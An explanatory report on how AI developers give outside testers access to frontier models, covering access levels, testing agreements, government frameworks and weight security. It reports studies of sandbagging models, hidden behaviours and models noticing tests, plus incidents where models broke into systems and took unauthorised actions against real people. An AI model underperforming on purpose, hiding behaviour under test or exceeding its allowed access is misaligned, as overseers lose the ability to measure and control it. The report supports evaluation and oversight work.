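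These results weaken the case for handing over weights to look for hidden behaviour, but they do not settle the question. The agent was a fairly small model and often misread the long, noisy white-box output, so a skilled human team might do better with the same output. Sheshadri and colleagues also used narrow fine-tuning to teach the models their behaviours, which may make those behaviours easier to find than faults that arise by accident. Most of the authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, so this study also came from people with a stake in the question.

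"Black-box" access here also includes more than an ordinary customer gets. Some of the best tools let the tester write the opening words of the model's reply, or have the model continue plain text outside the chat format. A public interface may not allow either, so a developer may have to enable them before testers can get these results.

Neither study gave its auditors fine-tuning as a tool, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do during a test. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the testing organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One prepared five models, two of which scored below their real ability on some tests, and the other had to find the sandbagging models.

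In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read replies, try different prompts and examine activations, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labeling all three honest ones as sandbagging. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. They classified two correctly, while random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

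Fine-tuning was far better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one correct worked example from the test restored every sandbagging model to its full ability. It also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters to a tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the score after fine-tuning is the relevant one. Taylor and colleagues warn that models which underperform for their own reasons may be harder to restore than the ones they built. Training on other tasks did not work, so testers need to be able to train on examples from their own tests.

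Internals may be more useful for finding out whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly notice tests and change their behaviour. There is still little evidence that testers can detect this recognition from the activations. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) studied 11 Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and found that a simple classifier trained on the activations generally separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than the models' own answers did.

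The largest gap was in Llama 3.2 1B. The classifier scored 0.873, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's answers were right 50.8% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and this tiny model often failed to answer in a usable form, so the gap may reflect difficulty answering rather than concealment.

### The least access each test needs

Hurel and colleagues found no widely accepted framework that matches kinds of tests to the access they require. The studies above are enough for a rough match. Whether testers need the weights often depends on whether the developer plans to publish them.

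Testers checking a closed model for dangerous knowledge usually need an interface to a helpful-only version, because with the normal version they can't easily tell a refusal from ignorance. OpenAI gave the UK institute helpful-only versions, prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists a helpful-only or untuned model without filters as the deepest access that OpenAI gave its outside testers.

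Testers who use a helpful-only version rely on the developer to make it well. Taylor and colleagues mention that training a model to stop refusing could also make it underperform in less obvious ways, in which case testers would unknowingly underestimate the danger. Hosted fine-tuning lets testers check for this. They also need hosted fine-tuning whenever the developer has tried to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, as the rise from 26% to 66% shows.

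An interface is enough to test a closed model's refusals, preferably with filters that testers can turn on and off. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers versions that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then refine it against stronger defences. In Anthropic's own judgement, this led to more sophisticated findings. For an open-weight model, the same test only shows how the model responds to users who haven't modified it.

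An interface is least adequate for testing the durability of safeguards, because testers need to fine-tune the model on their own data and then repeat the tests for knowledge and refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names full-access audits and filtering the training data as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. It also calls tests under hostile fine-tuning a crucial step before release. The ranking of techniques is the best guess of the institute's technical staff.

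Developers have not always tested for tampering before release. Che and colleagues noted that Meta's reported tests before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include it. OpenAI ran fine-tuning studies on gpt-oss before its 2025 release, and Thinking Machines did the same for Inkling before its 2026 release. *TamperBench* (2026) now offers a common set of tampering attacks and defences, with measures of both harmful answers and general ability, so testers no longer have to build their own. Some tampering tests change a model's internals without fine-tuning it, and testers need hosted access to those internals to run them.

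This test should cover quantised copies as well as the full-precision model, because hobbyists commonly run quantised copies and other researchers have found that quantisation can weaken unlearning.

For a closed model, durability matters mainly if customers can fine-tune it. The same test would also show what a thief could do with the weights, which a developer might want to know.

**Hidden behaviour.** Testers should begin with an interface that lets them write part of the model's reply, since black-box tools did best in both direct comparisons. Hosted access to the model's internals is worth adding where a fault would be serious, but nobody should rely on a clean result from either. On the hardest quarter of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, the agent succeeded in about 22% of runs on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Testers need hosted fine-tuning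 to find out whether a model is hiding an ability.

| Test | Least access if the model will stay closed | Least access if the developer will publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Interface to a helpful-only version; hosted fine-tuning if the developer tried to remove the knowledge | Hosted fine-tuning |
| Refusals | Interface, with filters that testers can switch off | Interface, for ordinary use only |
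| Durability of safeguards | Hosted fine-tuning, if customers can fine-tune the model | Hosted fine-tuning on the testers' own data; hosted internals for other kinds of tampering |
| Hidden behaviour | Interface that lets testers write part of the reply; hosted internals as a supplement | The same |
| Hidden abilities | Hosted fine-tuning | Hosted fine-tuning |
| Recognising a test | Hosted internals | Hosted internals |

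None of these tests strictly requires giving testers a copy of the weights. Most need the access levels that Charnock and colleagues call AL1 or AL2, and only the work on internals needs AL3.

### Whether hosted access is enough

A developer can therefore object that sending out copies of the weights risks a leak for almost no benefit. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out that in several studies, researchers undid models' safeguards through fine-tuning services, without holding the weights. Hosted access also saves testers from finding the hardware to run a very large model.

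Casper, Ezell and colleagues describe a way to make hosted access more flexible. The developer gives testers complete access to a mock version of the model and its data. The testers write and debug their tests on the mock version, then submit them for the developer to run on the real model.

Hosted access, though, leaves testers dependent on the developer's tools and honesty. They can use only the methods the interface supports, and they have to ask the developer's engineers for anything new. The UK institute's access to OpenAI's systems required custom work by OpenAI. Developers also still rarely offer hosted access to a model's full internals. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the testing organisation METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That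 access was unusually deep, but raw reasoning is still output. Apollo Research was still calling for white-box access in May 2026. A developer that refuses to send a copy of the weights on the grounds that hosted access is just as good should offer hosted access to the internals.

It is harder to guard against a dishonest developer. Testers who work through an interface can't see which version of the model is answering them, or whether a filter is really off when the developer says it is. The developer may also be able to read their prompts and train the model on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, auditors rely on interface access for a few weeks or months, accept the company's statements largely at face value and can't detect deliberate concealment. At the second, they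 work for months, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model's statistical behaviour matches that of the public service. The paper very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the second.

With a copy of the weights, testers could run any method they liked and repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model, without the developer seeing their questions. A copy would do less to protect them from a dishonest developer, who still chooses which file to send. The file also contains none of the training data, code or internal test results that Casper, Ezell and colleagues consider necessary for a thorough audit.

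If the developer publishes the weights, testers who have a copy can compare it with the public one and see whether anything changed. If the model stays closed, they can't inspect the file behind the public service and can only compare answers, which they can also do with hosted access. A copy is therefore least useful for checking a developer's honesty when the model will stay closed, which is also when a leak would do the most damage.

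The best reason to give testers a closed model's weights is probably that the developer must not see the test. For instance, a government institute might have secret questions about nuclear weapons that it can't send to a company's servers. The alternative is a hosted environment that the developer can't look into. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one built on secure chips, but only with small systems that were not in public use.

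## Choosing the testers and agreeing the terms

After deciding how much access to give testers, a developer has to choose the testers and set the terms they must agree to. OpenAI and Meta each did this for a language model before LLaMA, and nobody has publicly reported a leak from either scheme.

### GPT-2 and OPT-175B

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt into several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest of four versions in February and ending with the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November. From May, it also shared the larger versions with selected researchers before publishing them.

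By August 2019, OpenAI had named four academic partners to study GPT-2. Cornell tested whether readers believed news stories written by the model. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's text after fine-tuning. OpenAI had no fine-tuning service at the time, so partners who wanted to fine-tune the model needed a copy of it. Today they could probably do the same work through hosted access.

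The partners signed a written agreement for non-commercial use, and OpenAI published a version of it for other organisations to reuse. The partners had the weights for up to six months before the full release, but four recipients are too few to prove much. If each had a 50% chance of leaking the file, there would still be about a one in sixteen chance that none of them did. The file also became somewhat less attractive in August 2019, when two Brown University researchers published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

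Meta's scheme was much broader. In May 2022 it released OPT, a family of models whose largest version, OPT-175B, was the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. Anyone could download most of the smaller versions, but Meta required an application for the largest, which it offered to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry laboratories. The licence allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited military use, surveillance and biometric processing. Recipients could not transfer their rights, and Meta could revoke those rights. Meta does not seem to have published how many people it approved.

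Nine months later Meta offered LLaMA to the same kinds of applicants, also for non-commercial research, and it leaked within a week. The terms probably don't explain why LLaMA leaked and OPT-175B didn't. OPT-175B takes up 350 GB at 16 bits per weight and needed several data-centre processors to run. Hobbyists could run the smallest LLaMA at home, so far more people had a reason to want the file.

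In 2022, people without approval could send prompts to OPT-175B through a public website run by Alpa, a research project led from the University of California, Berkeley. This did little harm because Meta wanted people to study the model, but the same access would defeat the purpose of a confidential test. An agreement for an unreleased model should forbid testers from letting others use it, as well as from passing on its weights.

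### What each clause can enforce

An agreement binds only the people and organisations that sign it. If a tester breaks it, the developer can end the tester's access, refuse to work with them again or sue. The developer can't enforce the agreement against a stranger who downloads the leaked file. It would have to rely on copyright or trade-secret law instead, and it is unclear whether copyright protects weights.

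The clause on permitted uses should name the project and exclude everything else, including commercial use and training other models on the answers. It should also protect the testers by explicitly allowing the questions they need to ask that the developer's ordinary terms of use prohibit, such as those that measure whether a model can help with a weapon. With hosted access, the developer can see most violations in its logs and close the account. If the tester has a copy of the weights, the developer will hear about misuse only if somebody reports it or the results become public.

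The Mistral leak shows why a developer needs to know which individuals can copy the file. The agreement should list every person with access and require the tester to report when someone joins or leaves. If each person also signs, the developer has a claim against them as well as against their employer. If the developer hosts the model, it can enforce the list by giving each person a separate login. If it hands over a copy, it has to trust the tester to control access, though a short list still makes a leak easier to investigate.

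Storage terms cover where the weights may be kept, who administers those machines and whether testers may make further copies, including quantised ones. These are among the few terms a developer can check in advance, because it can inspect the tester's systems and refuse to send anything until they meet its standard. After sending the weights, it needs a right to inspect those systems again.

Testers should have to delete the weights by a fixed date, along with backups and any versions they fine-tuned. They can certify the deletion in writing, but nobody can prove that no copy remains. The certificate is useful mainly if a copy later surfaces, because it makes the breach clear. Deletion matters less once the developer has published the model, because the tester's copy of the same file is then harmless, but a helpful-only version is still sensitive. Testers who want to repeat a test later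 don't have to keep a copy if the developer keeps the exact version and promises to reopen access.

The developer and the testers have opposing interests in what gets published. METR, which tested GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, worked under a non-disclosure agreement and reported that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published about the test. A developer has good reason to remove trade secrets or instructions for an attack. If it can also block unwelcome conclusions, readers can't tell whether a favourable report means the model did well.

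A deadline helps with this. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice cannot normally make outside evaluators of a released model wait more than 30 business days to publish, counted from when the developer learns of the findings. They can require a longer delay only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. The same rule in an agreement for testing before release would let a tester publish without permission after the deadline, though the developer could still decline to invite that tester again.

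Liability clauses give a developer limited protection against leaks. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a university department or small non-profit could pay. Testers will usually insist on a cap, and no payment would retrieve leaked weights. The risk of a large bill might make an organisation more careful, but it would probably also drive away the independent testers that a developer should want.

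The agreement also has to settle who pays if the model harms someone else during a test. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports two such cases. Irregular, a testing company, misconfigured a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the model gained internet access, broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the institute had deliberately given internet access, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. A developer choosing testers therefore needs to know whether they can contain a model as well as keep it confidential.

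Finally, testers should have to report a suspected breach to the developer within hours. This is separate from any legal duty the developer has to report a leak. Prompt notice lets the developer close accounts and cancel download links, such as the one left in the LLaMA torrent. But a tester who has lost the file has a reason to delay, and the developer may never find out about a breach that the tester hides.

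### The British and American institutes

Government institutes now do much of the testing before release. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and it tests models that companies volunteer. In April 2026, it found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute can't require companies to submit models. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that a body in this position "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

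The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

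Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The group with access could therefore be much larger than CAISI's own staff, and a clause that named only CAISI employees would not cover everyone in it. NIST did not say in its announcement where the models run, who deletes them afterwards or what the evaluators may publish.

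### The American framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that added a second route for government testing, run mainly by national security agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

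The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". Accounts of the order often describe it as the period before public release, which may come much later. The government helps to choose the partners, and their early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. They will probably be mostly defenders, such as companies securing their own systems, rather than independent testers.

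The order requires terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves their content to the framework. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients to expect careful negotiation over what they hand over, how the government treats trade secrets and weights, and who gets access and for how long. It also pointed out that the government cannot veto a launch.

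Developers would be unwise to rely on the order for protection if something leaked, because its final section rules out any right that a company could enforce in court against the government or its employees. They would need a separate agreement or other laws, such as the one that makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority.

The White House finished the framework by early August and went through it on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but did not publish it. Under the order, the threshold for covered models is classified but the framework is not. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

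Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible, which means testing something near the real product but leaves less time to fix it.

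Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. This could mean government employees, which would make it an ordinary precaution against leaks. Nolan read it as a limit on the company's own staff, which would be a much bigger concession, since developers often use new models internally before release. Without the text, it is hard to say which reading is right.

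The framework leaves out open models and does not restrict them after release. Open-weight developers avoid a possible delay but lose a route to government testing. Some told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Others worried that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. The exclusion is odd from a safety point of view, because nobody can recall published weights. These developers could presumably still approach CAISI, whose agreements are separate from the framework.

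Critics have focused on the secrecy and on who makes the decisions. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. Liu also notes that the government has no published criteria for a trusted partner, and suggests that NIST write them.

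Liu also proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies they would assess. This seems a sensible way to choose testers for dangerous models more generally, though it would add time and cost to a 30-day review.

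The text apparently remained secret that autumn. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right was calling for its publication in September. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. There is no public sign that the White House has revised the text since August, though it could do so without outsiders noticing. The visible change was in how the White House treated Britain.

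### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to the UK institute before launch, but had given access to comparable American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not explain why.

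A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Anthropic had described Mythos 5.1 as available only to some US organisations and said it was working with the government to widen access. Still, nobody has published a request that mentions Mythos 5.1, and the policy can't have been a complete ban, because the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at around the same time. American officials may have tested that model first.

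Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on 22 September. Once they were on sale, the institute could use them like any customer. But it would have lost the chance to test them before release, when its findings could still change the product, and probably access to the versions without safeguards.

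The White House gave way within weeks. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access after close work with the US government. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

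The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The US government had restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, which temporarily cut off foreign users.

A developer and a foreign tester can agree on all terms and still have their arrangement stopped by a government that is not party to it. Their agreement should cover what happens then, including whether the tester may finish its work and publish what it has already found. The problem would be worse if the tester held the weights, because a government that objects to a foreign institute sending prompts to a model would presumably object far more to its having a copy.

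### Whether any institute has held the weights

There is no public evidence that the UK institute or CAISI has ever held the weights of an unreleased closed model. The British arrangements described publicly give access to models through the developers' systems, and the trial with Anthropic on secure chips used only small models.

The American evidence is harder to interpret because it doesn't show who owns the machines. Testing in a classified environment means running the model on machines cleared for secret work, which could belong to the government or to a cloud company that runs classified data centres. Under the August framework, the models are "stored" somewhere secure, which suggests a separate copy, but nobody has reported whose machines would hold it.

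The closest known case involves a government laboratory that wanted to use a model. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientific and national security research. This would put the weights on government hardware, so a developer will sometimes accept that risk for a customer with strong physical security. The case is much weaker evidence that a developer would do so for a testing institute with many visiting evaluators and a new model every few weeks.

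### What the EU code asks for

The EU's code of practice has more detailed public terms than any of these arrangements. Its safety chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", which EU law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers who sign the chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate such a model, in addition to their own tests. The outsiders need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information.

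In return, the developer should give testers enough access, information, time and computing power to test the model properly. Where appropriate, that access includes activations, gradients and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The developer may not store or analyse the testers' prompts and results without their permission.

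None of this requires a developer to send out weights. For testing after release, the code lists several ways to give access, including an interface, work on the developer's premises, hardware that the developer supplies, and publishing the weights. Supplying the hardware is a middle course, because the developer configures the machine and can take it back. The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could obtain unreleased weights. A tester with a copy poses much the same risk, so it would make sense to check testers too.

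A developer must use outside evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, or it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The first exception could matter a good deal for open-weight models, which usually trail the best closed ones. But the developer must know the earlier model well, so it can't just cite a rival's closed product.

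Mistral and Amazon both signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, two recent open-weight models, would therefore need outside evaluation if they pose systemic risk as EU law defines it and neither exception applies. Thinking Machines had outsiders test its open-weight model Inkling directly. OpenAI instead asked outside experts to review how it had fine-tuned gpt-oss for dangerous uses, and gave them a draft paper and unpublished details of the method. Such a review can find flaws in a developer's tests without putting a copy of the weights at risk, but the reviewers have to trust the reported results.

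## Keeping the weights secure while they are tested

An agreement may deter testers from passing on the weights, but it doesn't stop others from stealing them. The extra risk a developer takes by sharing depends on who might want the weights and how well the developer already protects them.

### How well developers protect their own weights

Most people in the field measure the security of model weights on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professionals looking for an easy target. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of the leading state agencies, and level 5 attacks that the most capable states treat as a top priority. According to a summary of the same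 name by Irregular, a testing company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, there are 38 distinct ways to attack the weights.

Developers publish little about where they stand on this scale. In an undated talk called *Security*, the head of a task force on level 5 estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. She was guessing, because no company had said so publicly.

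According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Anthropic claims in two of its 2026 risk reports to be protected against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not against states or sophisticated insiders. That is roughly level 3 without the protection against sophisticated insiders.

Google DeepMind's safety framework sets security targets "generally aligned" with RAND's levels, which means they follow the levels' goals but not their concrete measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company recommending level 2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, level 3 for those that greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. DeepMind adds that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4 together. These are targets, so they don't show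 what protection DeepMind has today.

Other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outsiders can't easily check the commitments that do exist. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that regulators and auditors still lack practical ways to verify whether a company meets a given security standard. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, though they disclose this and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

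Nobody appears to have reached level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a first version of a standard meant to make that level possible by 2028 or 2029. Until then, a state that badly wanted a model could probably steal it from the developer, even if no tester had a copy.

The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its cloud providers. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied to the post, and the accusation in its title is disputable, but the general point about cloud providers holds. The intruders at Fireworks AI, for example, got in through one.

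The same reasoning applies to testers. If a developer at level 3 sends its weights to a university department at level 1, a professional looking for an easy target may be able to steal them from the department.

### A copy on the tester's machines

To hand over a copy safely, the developer encrypts the file and sends the key separately. The tester can keep the file encrypted on disk but has to decrypt it into memory to run the model. Anyone who controls the machines can then copy it, including the testers, the technicians who run their servers, the company that rents out those servers, and anyone who breaks in.

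The testers can work in private, but they have to pay for hardware. Llama 3.1 405B is 810 GB, so holding its weights takes at least eleven graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. Securing those machines to the developer's standard could easily cost a small organisation more than the tests themselves.

A developer could avoid some of this by sending testers a sealed device that runs the model but won't release the weights, though someone still has to design and build one. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-resistant module of this kind eighth among their ten most important security projects.

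Handing over the files is the oldest of the four arrangements. OpenAI did it with GPT-2 in 2019, but developers of closed models now rarely agree to it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that usually only evaluators with deep ties to a developer, such as its employees, get the weights of a leading model. They know of no outside evaluator that received an unprotected copy so that it could keep its test questions secret. Most of them work for Google or for OpenMined, a non-profit that builds an alternative to handing over the files, but their account is consistent with the lack of public evidence that the British or American institute has held such a copy.

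### The developer's own servers

With hosted access, the developer gives each tester a temporary account and the weight file stays where it was. The same people could steal the file as before testing: the developer's staff, its cloud providers and intruders.

Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who see word probabilities may still be able to calculate a model's size and parts of its design, which a developer would rather keep private. Researchers have recovered the exact final layer of a commercial model in this way, but that is only one of many layers and far from a working copy.

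Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions used in other industries, including accounts that are disabled automatically, access only to what the test requires, and a log of everything each tester does. The developer needs staff to set this up, and the few people who know how may be busy. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to deal with the testers, and following a common standard so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail.

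Hosted access can support every kind of test if the developer builds the tools. Some already exist, such as the UK AI Security Institute's vllm-lens, which is free and reads activations from models running on vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Chat and fine-tuning through an interface are routine in 2026, but access to the internals of closed models is still rare. The main weakness of hosted access for testers is that the developer can see their questions.

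### A secure enclave

A secure enclave is a part of a chip that keeps data encrypted in memory while the chip works on it, so even the operator of the machine can't read it. This lets the developer hide its weights from the testers while the testers hide their questions from the developer.

The chip's manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates confirming that the chip is genuine. When an enclave starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key derived from those numbers. Anyone can then check that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the enclave loaded the software they expected.

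Trask and colleagues describe how a test works:

1. One side rents the machine. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
2. Both sides request the signed fingerprint and compare it with the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the testers upload their questions and scoring code, all through encrypted connections.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, provided that a checking tool confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
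5. The enclave runs the test and releases only the agreed results. The owner then shuts it down, which destroys the temporary encryption key.

If all of this works, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to get at the data. A flaw in the enclave's software could also expose it.

Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a commercial model on 27 August 2026, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private questions about harmful content. The 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public material (the old GPT-2 model and five rows of a biology dataset), so neither side risked exposing anything secret.

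The 2026 pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100. Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of under 5% for the extra computing and don't report measuring it themselves. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing did.

The testers still had to trust Google a good deal, because Google made the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that checked the signed fingerprints. Some of Gemini's code also relied on Google's private software, which AVERI could not inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Google took little risk with its weights, which stayed in its own cloud throughout. The pilot is therefore better evidence that enclaves can protect test questions than that a developer could safely send its weights to someone else's machines.

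It also involved only prompts and a small model. The largest models run on many machines at once, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to them.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried reading a large model's internals inside an enclave. It used GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 processors. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, reported the results for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave. Ordinary use took 6.7% longer inside the enclave than outside it, and reading the activations with vllm-lens took 33.4% longer.

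The difference comes from how the graphics processor receives its instructions. Normally the software records the steps for producing one word and then replays them with a single command. To copy out activations, vllm-lens has to send the steps one at a time, and in an enclave the machine encrypts all that traffic.

On another model, reading activations with vllm-lens added more time than the enclave did. One run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with vllm-lens, and 2.168 seconds with vllm-lens inside the enclave. Testers who can accept the delay from reading activations can probably accept the further delay from using an enclave.

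Experts disagree about how ready enclaves are. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* judges the technology ready for production but says that the tools for testing a model's internals inside an enclave still need to be built and validated. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, considers enclaves very difficult to use securely because the software is immature and a complete setup needs deep expertise. Gekker and colleagues also see a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products, although the experts they consulted ranked enclaves fourth among their most important projects.

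For now, a developer could reasonably use an enclave for prompts and a small model, and keep a large one on its own servers.

### A room at the developer's offices

In the last arrangement, testers go to where the weights are kept and work in a closed room on a machine with no internet connection. They leave their phones and laptops outside and take away only results that the developer has checked. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) discusses on-site work under strict rules, alongside enclaves and legal measures. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use review rooms, escorts and background checks for outside inspectors.

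A thief would need to get into the room or have help from someone inside. The main danger is that someone copies the weights to a storage device, since a memory stick can hold a model the size of gpt-oss-120b. The developer can lock the computer's ports, keep it in another room, and give testers only a screen and keyboard.

Testers working at the developer's site can fine-tune the model and examine its internals, but only while they are there and only with software the developer has allowed in. Under the EU code's minimum of 20 business days, a team of five would be away from home for four weeks, with a member of the developer's staff on hand throughout. The developer could also look at the testers' questions afterwards, which would rule out this arrangement for a government's tests of the model's weapons capabilities. For those tests, the developer might bring its own machine to the government's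 secure site. The high-security environments in the American framework may work like this, but the text isn't public, so outsiders can't confirm it.

The technology is simple and well understood. But there are few public accounts of developers using such rooms for white-box tests, so their cost in practice is mostly guesswork.

| Arrangement | Who could take the file | Tests that remain possible | Main costs | State in 2026 |
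|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy on the tester's machines | Everyone who could before, plus the tester's staff, its technicians, its cloud provider and intruders there | All, in private | Hardware and security for the tester | Old and simple, but rare for closed models |
| Developer's own servers | The developer's staff, its cloud providers and intruders | All, if the developer builds the tools; the developer can see the questions | Staff time for the developer | Routine for prompts and fine-tuning, rare for internals |
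| Secure enclave | Cloud company and chip maker together, or anyone who finds a flaw in the software | Prompts in private; internals in early trials | Legal work, code review and expertise | One pilot with a commercial model |
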